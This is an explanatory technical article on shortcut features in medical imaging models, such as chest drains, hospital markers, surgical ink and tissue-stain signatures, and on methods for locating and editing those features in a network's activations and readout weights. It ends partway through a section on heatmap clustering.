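# Removing shortcut features from medical imaging models by editing their internals

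## Shortcut features and the parts of an imaging model that can be edited

A medical imaging model is usually a neural network that takes in a picture of the body, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for how likely a disease is. Developers train the network on thousands of labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its scores match the labels. The network can learn to use any visual cue that improves the match. A shortcut feature is an image cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, so it fails where the correlation changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a model that uses a shortcut does well on test images collected in the same way as the training images, and that the failure appears only on images that differ systematically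 from them.

The best-known example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray it often shows as a faint line where the edge of the lung has pulled away. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out, and the tube is much easier to see than the line. Hospital archives contain many X-rays taken after the drain went in, all labelled "pneumothorax", so a network trained on them can score well by recognising the tube. That defeats the purpose of a pneumothorax detector, which is valuable for finding patients before anyone has inserted a tube, as Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*.

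The example comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). A radiologist on the team reviewed the errors of an existing pneumothorax detector and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then measured the detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 50% is guessing. The AUROC was 94% on cases with a drain and 77% on those without. The detector therefore did worse on the more dangerous cases, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. Because 80% of the positive test cases had a drain, the overall AUROC was still 87%. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap on a second collection of X-rays, 85%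 against 77%. Most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them, according to a review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*.

### Why ordinary training produces the shortcut

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays for training and another 1,000, with the same mix, for testing. The counts below and the detector's test results are invented.

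| | Drain visible | No drain visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | 180 images, 178 correct (99%) | 20 images, 8 correct (40%) |
| No pneumothorax | 10 images, 5 correct (50%) | 790 images, 787 correct (99.6%) |

The detector classifies 978 of the 1,000 images correctly (97.8%) and finds 186 of the 200 collapsed lungs (93%), but it misses 12 of the 20 in untreated patients. This failure shows up in worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining disease status with shortcut status, which is 40% here. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) helped popularize the measure. It introduced Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

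Filling in such a table for real X-rays is hard because the datasets seldom record drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) had to use labels from an automatic drain detector for the patients without pneumothorax. They inspected five of the images by eye, and three labelled "no drain" showed a drain.

A model can score well on the invented data by detecting only the drain, without using any information about the lungs. A rule that scores an image 1 if a drain is visible and 0 otherwise gets 970 of 1,000 images right, with an AUROC of 94% (counting ties as half). The rule fails on two other kinds of test set. In a balanced test set, where the shortcut is unrelated to the disease, its AUROC drops to 50%. In an inverted test set, where the relationship between the shortcut and the disease is the reverse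 of that in training, it does worse than guessing.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) uses calibration, the match between a model's scores and actual frequencies, to explain why training settles on something close to this rule when the network could also learn the lung edge. Ordinary training rewards calibration within each group of images the network can tell apart. Of the 190 images with a drain, 180 show a pneumothorax, so the odds are 18 to 1. Of the 810 without a drain, 20 do, so the odds are about 1 to 40. The network therefore learns a very different starting point for each group, and contrary evidence from the lung has to outweigh it.

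If an untreated patient's X-ray shows a line that is 20 times as common with pneumothorax as without it, the odds of pneumothorax rise from 1:40 to 1:2. That is a probability of about one third, so a detector with a 50% cut-off reports nothing. If another patient has a drain and a re-expanded lung, and a lung that looks this healthy is 10 times as common without pneumothorax as with it, the odds fall tenfold but are still 1.8:1, or 64%, and the detector raises a false alarm. The network has read the lung correctly in both cases.

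These probabilities are correct for the training hospital. They become wrong in, for example, an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet and one patient in ten has a pneumothorax. There the same faint line should give a probability of 69%, but the detector still gives 34%.

Networks also tend to favour features that are easy to extract, such as a drain. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how predictive a feature was separately from how easy it was to extract, and found that common vision networks can rely on an easily extracted feature more than its predictive value warrants. Another problem is that large networks can memorise the training images that the shortcut gets wrong. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, networks given ordinary training correctly classified at least 99.9% of even the worst group's *training* images, which left almost no error to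 push them towards a better rule.

### Encoder, readout and directions

A network processes an image in steps called layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The list of numbers a layer computes for an image is called an activation. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe how to split a network in two at any layer. The first part, called the encoder, turns an image into activations, and the second, called the readout, turns those activations into a prediction. The split is usually just before the last layer. In DenseNet-121, a network common in chest X-ray research, the activation at that point has 1,024 numbers.

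An activation made up of 1,024 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions, and a direction is a line along which such points can move. Directions are more useful than individual numbers because a single number rarely stands for one thing that a person could name, and one thing is often spread over many numbers. The shortcut direction is the line along which activations shift when the shortcut is present. Researchers can estimate it by collecting activations of images with and without a chosen feature, here the shortcut, and computing the direction that separates the two groups, called a concept activation vector (CAV).

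A toy version with two numbers is enough to see how the parts fit together. Let the first number be 1 if the lung edge is visible and 0 if not, and let the second do the same for the drain. The readout multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and subtracts a constant:

score = 2 × edge + 3 × drain − 2.5

A positive score means "pneumothorax". The readout is correct for a treated patient with a collapsed lung, (1, 1), who scores 2.5, and for a healthy person without a drain, (0, 0), who scores −2.5. It misses the pneumothorax in the untreated patient, (1, 0), who scores −0.5, and wrongly reports one in the patient whose lung has re-expanded around the drain, (0, 1), who scores 0.5. These errors fall on the two small groups in the table, even though the encoder represents all four patients perfectly.

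### Encoding and reliance

Keep the toy encoder and replace the readout with another one:

score = 2 × edge − 1

The model now gives the right answer for all four patients. The drain can still be read from the second number, but it no longer affects the prediction. A model encodes a shortcut if the shortcut can be read from its activations, and relies on it if changing the shortcut changes the prediction. Both toy models encode the drain, but only the one with a weight of 3 on it relies on it.

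If the readout is a single layer with weights *w*, moving an activation a distance *c* along a direction *d* of length 1 changes the score by *c* × (*w* · *d*), where *w* · *d* is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When *w* · *d* is zero, moving along *d* doesn't change the score, however clearly the encoder marks that direction. If the readout has several layers, no such formula holds in general, so one has to make the change and measure the score.

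People easily confuse encoding a shortcut with using it, because encoding is much simpler to test. The usual method is to freeze the encoder and see whether a new readout can be trained to predict the suspected shortcut. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, examined this method for patients' race and sex in chest X-ray models. They concluded that a positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information, and compared the method to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

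In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) show that models can encode age about equally well yet differ greatly in how much their performance varies with it. They trained many models to detect fluid around the lungs, some on data in which age was strongly related to the diagnosis and some on data in which it was not. They then selected models from both sets in which a new readout could estimate age about equally well, to within roughly nine years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in the models trained on the balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the biased data.

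A model can encode a shortcut feature without relying on it, so finding the drain in the activations does not prove that the model is faulty. A faulty model may also have a good encoder. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested a network trained on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with the same birds against plain grey. The network had learned what the birds look like but gave the background too much weight. Something similar seems to hold for the drain, since Kina and Petersen raised a detector's AUROC on an inverted test set from 23% to 73% by adjusting only its output scores.

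### Where a change can be made

There are four places inside a trained model where one can intervene, and they differ mainly in how much of the model they disturb.

- The activations, at prediction time. The weights stay as they are, and an extra step between encoder and readout alters each activation as it passes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes an early version, with added layers that stop the unwanted feature from travelling further. The simplest such step is projection, which removes from an activation its component along a given direction.
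- Sparse features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of thousands, many of which people can interpret. An editor can then switch off single features, as Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, did when they set scanner-specific features of prostate tissue images to zero.
- The readout weights. The encoder stays fixed, and a developer retrains the last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut does not predict the disease. In the toy model this turns the 3 into a 0. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, who tried the method on medical data, found that the retrained models could still be susceptible to shortcuts.
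- All the weights. Further training of the whole network can teach the encoder itself to drop or ignore the cue. It is the most powerful option, and it can also change the model's behaviour on images that have nothing to do with drains.

Even in the toy model, a small edit can go wrong in two ways. First, projecting out the drain sets the second number to zero for everyone. With the original readout, the score becomes 2 × edge − 2.5, which is never positive, so the detector misses every pneumothorax until somebody resets the constant. Second, the drain and edge directions may overlap. If the drain shifts activations along (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), it also changes the edge number, and projecting out that direction cuts an untreated patient's edge number from 1 to 0.64. This loss of diagnostic information from an edit aimed at a shortcut is called collateral damage.

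The alternative to all of these is to rebalance the data and train again, resampling or reweighting the training images so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This deals with the cause, but with the data in the invented table, a developer who equalises the four groups by discarding images keeps only ten from each, or 40 out of 1,000. One who reweights instead has to count each of the ten healthy patients with a drain 79 times as heavily as each of the 790 without, so the result depends on those ten X-rays. Both methods also require someone to label the drains first.

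Retraining from scratch is also becoming less practical, because many developers now start from a foundation model, a large encoder trained on many unlabelled images and reused for many diagnostic tasks. They often lack the means to retrain it, and changing its weights to correct pneumothorax detection would affect every other task that uses it. Foundation models still need correction, because an ordinary readout will use the chest drain if the model's activations encode it and it predicts the label.

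### Cues with and without medical meaning

A hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray contains no information about the patient's lungs, so if it predicts pneumonia, it does so only because of where the images came from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls such correlations sampling-induced and contrasts them with world-induced ones, which also exist outside the dataset. Collecting the data differently can remove a tag's predictive power. The correlation between drains and pneumothorax is world-induced, since drains accompany pneumothorax in any hospital that treats it, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

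*Source Matters* (2024) groups tags and hospital devices together as external objects in the image, separate from scanner effects such as noise and from patient characteristics. That grouping makes sense for locating a shortcut, but a distinction drawn by Pahde and colleagues is more useful for deciding whether to remove it. They separate artefacts that are irrelevant to the task from those that have a medical meaning without causing the outcome, such as the ink marks dermatologists make on skin.

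A drain belongs with the ink marks because it shows that a doctor has already found something. The signature of a portable X-ray machine also belongs with them, though less obviously. Staff use portable machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and those patients are more likely to have certain diseases. Removing that signature from a model therefore discards true information about risk. Brown and colleagues make the same point about age and sex, which are related to many diseases for biological reasons, so removing them from a model may lower its clinical performance.

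Whether to remove such a cue depends on what the model is for and cannot be decided from the network alone. A tool that sorts incoming emergency X-rays should not use the drain, because the patients it is meant to find do not have one. The case for removing the cue is weaker for a tool that checks whether a lung has re-expanded during treatment. Nearly all of its patients have drains, so the cue barely helps distinguish between them, and an edit could remove some of the lung signal for little gain.

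## Shortcuts documented in clinical imaging models

Some shortcuts, such as chest drains, are visible objects that are there for a medical reason. Some models also pick up shortcuts that are harder to spot, such as differences in grain or colour that reveal which hospital or machine an image came from. Nearly all the evidence comes from models that academics built or rebuilt for research. The exception is a skin cancer network approved for sale in Europe.

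### Hospitals and departments in pneumonia detection

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a research network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They tested it on new X-rays from both institutions and on 3,807 from a third source in Indiana. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, and the software that labelled them also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

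The network's AUROC was 93.1% on the mixed test set from the two training hospitals and 81.5% on images from Indiana. Much of the 93.1% came from telling the hospitals apart. AUROC compares each positive image with each negative one, and in roughly three quarters of those pairs the positive image came from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone therefore gave an AUROC of 86.1%. That ranking can't separate images from the same hospital, and within each hospital the network's AUROC was only 80.5% (Mount Sinai) and 73.3% (NIH), about the same as for networks trained on one hospital only (80.2% and 75.0%).

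A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital in its predictions. To test whether it did, the team assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

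| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% / 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% / 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% / 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did at the familiar hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise. The widening gap between the two columns is stronger evidence than the fall in Indiana alone.

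One cue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Shortcuts can also arise when a model is trained at a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly separated all 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set into those taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later inspected the images manually.

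### Text markers and image borders in COVID-19 detection

In 2020 many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a detector of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They used 408 positive images that others had collected from journal articles and websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH.

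The detector did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so differing definitions of "positive" do not explain the loss. A detector trained on the Spanish data, where the positives and negatives came from the same region but still from separate collections, failed on the American data.

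The team then looked for the cues with saliency maps, which show the pixels that contribute most to a prediction. The maps often highlighted the letters marking left and right, arrows drawn on the image, and the image edges. The team also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generator changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders.

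Both methods only identify possible shortcuts, so the researchers tested them by editing the images. Pasting in a left-right marker from a COVID-positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a marker from a negative image lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the patient's collarbones up to the top border also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources were positioned differently. Since the researchers changed only the cue in each experiment, the results show that the predictions depended on it.

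Testing at an outside hospital revealed this detector's reliance on shortcuts, but a good result there would not have ruled shortcuts out. An external test reveals a shortcut only if the correlation behind it differs between the hospitals, and some correlations hold at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, about equally well in both datasets. If more men than women test positive at both hospitals, a detector that has learned to recognise men will score better at both because of it. The team concluded that only a minority of its detector's performance came from genuine signs of disease, even though half of that performance had held up in the external test.

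External tests are imperfect, and they were also rare at the time. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a review in which 6% of 516 imaging studies had tested their models on outside data.

### Chest drains and hospital routine

The gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured between patients with and without a drain could instead be due to pneumothorax size, since doctors may leave small pneumothoraces undrained and small ones are hard to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence of the shortcut. Its pneumothorax model gave higher scores to X-rays with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. This held for both men and women and across datasets. Pneumothorax size cannot explain the higher scores in patients without a pneumothorax, although patients with drains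 may differ in other visible ways.

The detector's activations also reflect the presence of a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues automatically clustered the pneumothorax images by their activations, without using information about which patients had drains. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster where the detector made many errors, compared with 84% in the cluster where it made few.

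Besides drains, X-rays contain many other traces of how a hospital treats its patients. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, along with records of the patients and of how the hospital had handled each image. Networks could predict all 19 recorded variables from the image alone. The AUROC was 100% for the model of scanner, 79% for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 78% for the fracture itself. A model given only the hospital records, without the image, predicted fractures better, with an AUROC of 89%.

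The team then tested its fracture detector on images in which those variables no longer predicted fracture. It used the same 207 fracture images in every test set, but chose the images without fractures from patients who were increasingly similar to the fracture patients.

| Fracture and non-fracture images matched on | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (random choice) | 77% |
| Age and sex | 76% |
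| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 67% |
| Also scanner, order priority and other hospital variables | 52% |

The final figure is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The matching also removed some medically valid information, since a recent fall makes a fracture more likely at any hospital. But the doctor who reads the score usually knows about the fall already and may count it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor by combining the detector's score with the patient data as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUROC of 84%, compared with 86% for a single model that learned from both together.

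An earlier hip fracture detector, which two members of the team had helped build, passed the same test, scoring 99% both before and after matching. The test was less strict because fewer variables were available for matching. Even so, a detector that performs this well on matched patients must detect most fractures directly. Evidently, the same hospital routines can exist without a model relying on them much.

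### Ink, rulers and plasters in melanoma detection

The evidence on marketed devices comes from dermatology. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images of skin growths. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Because both pictures showed the same growth, a difference in the network's score suggests an effect of the ink.

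| | Melanomas detected | False alarms among benign moles | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 96.9% |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 92.2% |
| Ink cropped out of the picture | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 99.3% |

Ink markings more than tripled false positives but lowered the AUROC by less than five points. The ink raised the scores of benign and malignant moles alike, so their ranking, which the AUROC measures, changed little. But a device compares each score with a fixed cut-off, and the higher scores pushed more benign moles past it. A developer who reported only the AUROC would have missed most of the damage.

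Cropping the images around the moles worked better than using images of moles without ink. Other features around the moles may also have raised the scores, but cropping also makes the mole larger in the image, which may have helped. The researchers suspected that melanomas in the training images were marked with ink more often than benign moles.

The same research group later tested scale bars, the printed or superimposed rulers that show a mole's size, in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), again on a network already on the market. According to the abstract in Physician's Weekly, a news service for doctors, four kinds of scale bar significantly reduced the share of benign moles that the network cleared, to between 0% (every benign mole flagged) and 43.9%. One of the bars lowered the AUROC to 52%.

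Research models show similar effects. Kelly and colleagues describe a network that was more likely to call a skin growth malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside cancers. In one widely used public collection, coloured plasters appear beside benign moles, so a network can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that the mole is harmless. This shortcut is more dangerous because it can lead the network to miss a cancer.

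### Skull-stripping in Alzheimer's MRI

Developers can also create a shortcut while preparing the data. Before training a network on brain scans, they commonly run software that removes the skull and leaves the brain on a black background, a step called skull-stripping. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of this step on research networks, using 990 scans from Alzheimer's patients and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex.

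Average accuracy was 71% on whole-head scans and 82% on skull-stripped ones. The team then reduced the scans to pure black and white, which removes the fine contrast between grey and white matter. Networks trained on the stripped scans still reached 78% to 82%. Heat maps showed that they relied mainly on the outline of the brain, which the stripping software had created.

This case is less clear than the ink or the text markers. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline contains genuine evidence as well as any errors the software makes. Unlike DeGrave and colleagues, who changed only the markers, the researchers did not change the outline while keeping the brain constant. Most of their statistical comparisons between the differently prepared scans found no significant difference in performance. The results establish that the networks made little use of tissue contrast, but not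 how much of the outline's predictive value comes from the software and how much from the disease.

### Hospital signatures in digital pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue. A laboratory preserves the tissue, slices it, colours it with two dyes and scans the slide, and each step varies between hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows that in one widely used set of lymph node slides, those from one Dutch hospital are markedly more purple than those from another.

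Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive with more than 20,000 slides from many hospitals. In six types of cancer, a network identified which hospital had submitted a slide with an average AUROC between 96.4% and 99.8%. A model given patients' clinical characteristics instead of the slides averaged 62.3%, so the hospital signature in the slides seems to come mostly from how hospitals prepare them and less from whom they treat.

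A common remedy is stain normalisation, in which software adjusts all slides to the same colour scheme. Recognition of the source hospital stayed above 85% with every version the team tried. Slides from different hospitals also differ in texture, and normalisation hardly affected those differences.

Howard and colleagues tested whether the signature influenced predictions by training and testing models with two kinds of data split. The usual split puts slides from every hospital in both the training and the test data. The stricter split puts all of a hospital's slides in one or the other, so learning a hospital's signature does not help on the test data. Of the 56 characteristics that the models could predict under the usual split, 51 became harder to predict under the stricter one and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUROC for predicting the genetic ancestry of breast cancer patients dropped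 from 79.8% to 50.7%. Performance mostly changed little for characteristics with a well-known effect on the tissue, such as tumour grade.

Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter test can exaggerate the problem, because it also discounts real biological associations that exist at only one hospital. Even so, the predictions that pass the test are the ones pathologists would expect to pass.

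Training on medical images does not necessarily teach a network to ignore the hospital's signature. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks of the same design on 8,579 slides from the same archive. Activations from the network trained on everyday photographs predicted the hospital with 70% accuracy, while those from the network trained to classify cancers on that archive did so with over 86% accuracy.

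### Whether larger models have reduced the problem

These models were small by current standards. Most new pathology tools start from a foundation model, which can remain sensitive to differences between hospitals even when trained on slides from many of them. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 small tissue patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres.

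The robustness index uses the 50 patches whose activations are closest to those of each patch. It is the number of these neighbours with the same type of cancer divided by the number from the same centre, with both counts summed over all patches. If a typical patch has 30 neighbours with the same cancer and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. An index above 1 means that cancer type shapes the activations more than the centre does. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with an index of 1.2.

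Newer versions were not always better. Virchow2 improved on Virchow (0.93) and UNI2-h on UNI (0.93 against 0.88), but Phikon-v2 did worse than the original Phikon (0.74 against 0.84). A simple readout of Phikon-v2's activations identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

Besides measuring encoding with the index, de Jong and colleagues tested whether it affects predictions. They assigned each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours that caused misclassifications. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

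*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark that covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and used it to test 20 foundation models. The final version, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, reports robustness deficits in all 20. For every model, a simple readout could identify the medical centre that most patches came from, according to a figure in *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, an article on the Berlin health industry site HealthCapital.

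*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), describing this work, reports that the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. These scores use a revised index with a maximum of 1, so they are not comparable with Virchow2's earlier score of 1.2. Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This is some evidence that scale helps, but the models also differ in design and training method, and the correlation cannot separate these influences. Combining stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the activations did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

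*Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its three models are the most robust in its own comparison. But *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that foundation models encode the centre and scanner more prominently than the biology, however much data they are trained on. In July 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) still sought to add robustness to ten existing models, including Virchow2.

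Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, show how much the signature can harm performance. They trained readouts on several foundation models, including Virchow2 and UNI2-h, to distinguish tumour from normal tissue in slides from two Dutch hospitals. The readouts performed well when each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. When all the tumour patches came from one hospital and all the normal patches from the other, and the test set reversed this, the AUROC fell almost to zero. Stain normalisation recovered part of the loss.

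In such training data, hospital and disease coincide completely, so the readout can fit the labels using either one. The balanced experiment shows that the foundation models had encoded the tumour, so the result means that the hospital was easier to read. Zhang and colleagues avoided the failure on these slides by instructing a general-purpose AI model to describe the tissue in words, leaving out colour and brightness, and then training the readout on the descriptions. On lung cancer slides this method lost accuracy too, but it was the only one that stayed above 50% in the fully reversed test.

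Hospital signatures are weaker in larger models but remain present, so a developer who trains a readout on unbalanced data can still end up with one that detects the hospital.

### Sex, age and race

Patient characteristics leave traces across the whole image, in body size, bone density and organ shape. A model can encode such a characteristic without relying on it, as with age in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

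A difference in accuracy between groups of patients is weak evidence that a model relies on the feature that separates them, because the groups may differ in other ways. They may have a different mix of cases, which *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) ruled out by testing every group on the same combination of findings and labels. The model may also rely on a different shortcut. If drains are more common in one sex, a model that relies on drains will perform differently for men and women even if it doesn't use sex. *Slicing Through Bias* examined this explanation by equalising how often each sex had a drain and then comparing the sexes again.

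Hospital signatures can stand in for race in the same way. In Howard and colleagues' breast cancer data, only one hospital had a majority of patients with African ancestry. Models trained in the usual way wrongly assigned African ancestry to tissue from that hospital's patients with European ancestry more often than models trained without the hospital's data, though the comparison involved only 20 patients.

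### Which fixes suit which cues

If a cue occupies one region of the image, a developer can crop it out, cover it or paint it over before the model sees it. This works for ink beside a mole, but less well for a drain, which often crosses the lung that the model needs to examine. If the cue is spread over the whole image, the developer has to change the training data or the model's internals instead, as Witte and colleagues did with scanner features in prostate tissue. If the cue has a medical meaning, removing it by any method may discard useful information. The table applies these distinctions to the documented cases.

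| Cue | Position in the image | Medical meaning | Type of model | Implication for a fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-right markers, metal tokens | One region | None | Research | Cropping or covering removes the object, but other traces of the hospital remain |
| Scale bars | One region | None | Marketed | Cropping or leaving them out |
| Surgical ink, rulers | One region | A doctor was already concerned | Marketed (ink), research (rulers) | Cropping, if the cue does not touch the mole |
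| Chest drain | One region, often across the lung | A doctor has already treated the patient | Research | Covering may hide the lung edge; the case for removal depends on the model's purpose |
| Brain outline after skull-stripping | Around the brain | Partly, since the disease shrinks the brain | Research | Covering would also remove evidence of disease |
| Hospital or scanner signature in X-rays | Whole image | Usually none, but portable machines indicate sicker patients | Research | Changes to the data or the model's internals |
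| Staining and scanning of tissue slides | Whole image | None | Research, including foundation models | Changes to the data or internals; colour correction helps only partly |
| Sex, age, race | Whole image | Often, as sex and age affect the risk of many diseases | Research | Changes to the data or internals, with a high risk of losing diagnostic information |

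## Locating a shortcut inside a trained model

Developers need to know which part of a model's internals to change before they can edit out a shortcut. If they don't yet know what the shortcut is, they first have to discover it by examining what the model's predictions depend on. Once they have identified the cue and have images with and without it, they can estimate its direction in activation space.

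### Heatmaps of single predictions

The saliency maps that DeGrave and colleagues used on their COVID-19 detector are one kind of attribution heatmap, which colours each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. Another common kind comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Delzer and Bender (2026) explain LRP step by step in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The method starts with the model's score and passes it backwards through the layers to the pixels. Each unit (the part of a network that computes one number of an activation) receives a share of the score, which LRP divides among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

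In the toy model with the readout 2 × edge + 3 × drain − 2.5, a treated patient with a collapsed lung scores 2.5. LRP divides this score in the ratio 2:3, assigning 1 to the edge and 1.5 to the drain. In a real network, LRP would then trace both amounts back to the pixels that show the lung edge and the drain.

A heatmap explains only one prediction. If few images contain the shortcut cue, a developer may look at many sensible heatmaps before one reveals it. Heatmaps also can't separate cues that occupy the same pixels, such as the purple tint of a tissue slide and the cells it colors.

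### Clustering heatmaps across a dataset

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) deals with the first problem by comparing heatmaps in bulk. It computes a heatmap for every image of one class, measures how similar each pair is, and links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. It then uses these links to give each image a few coordinates, which place images with similar heatmaps close together. A person looks through the images in each cluster to see what they have in common. The analysis covers one class at a time because the clusters might otherwise just reproduce the classes.

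Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel works for a cue that is always in the same place. But a ruler can lie anywhere in the image, so two heatmaps that both highlight a ruler may highlight entirely different pixels. Stopping LRP at an intermediate layer solves this problem by making it possible to compare how much each unit contributed, regardless of where in the image it responded.

Pahde and colleagues tested both versions on four medical datasets. They examined cues already in the data and added others so that they would know exactly which examples contained the added cues.

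| Dataset | Cues already present | Cue added by the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISIC2019: 25,331 skin images | Plasters, rulers, ink, reflections | Black circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir: 10,662 endoscopy images | Insertion tubes, mainly in images without disease | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease |
| CheXpert: 28,878 chest X-rays | Pacemakers, mainly with enlarged hearts | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |
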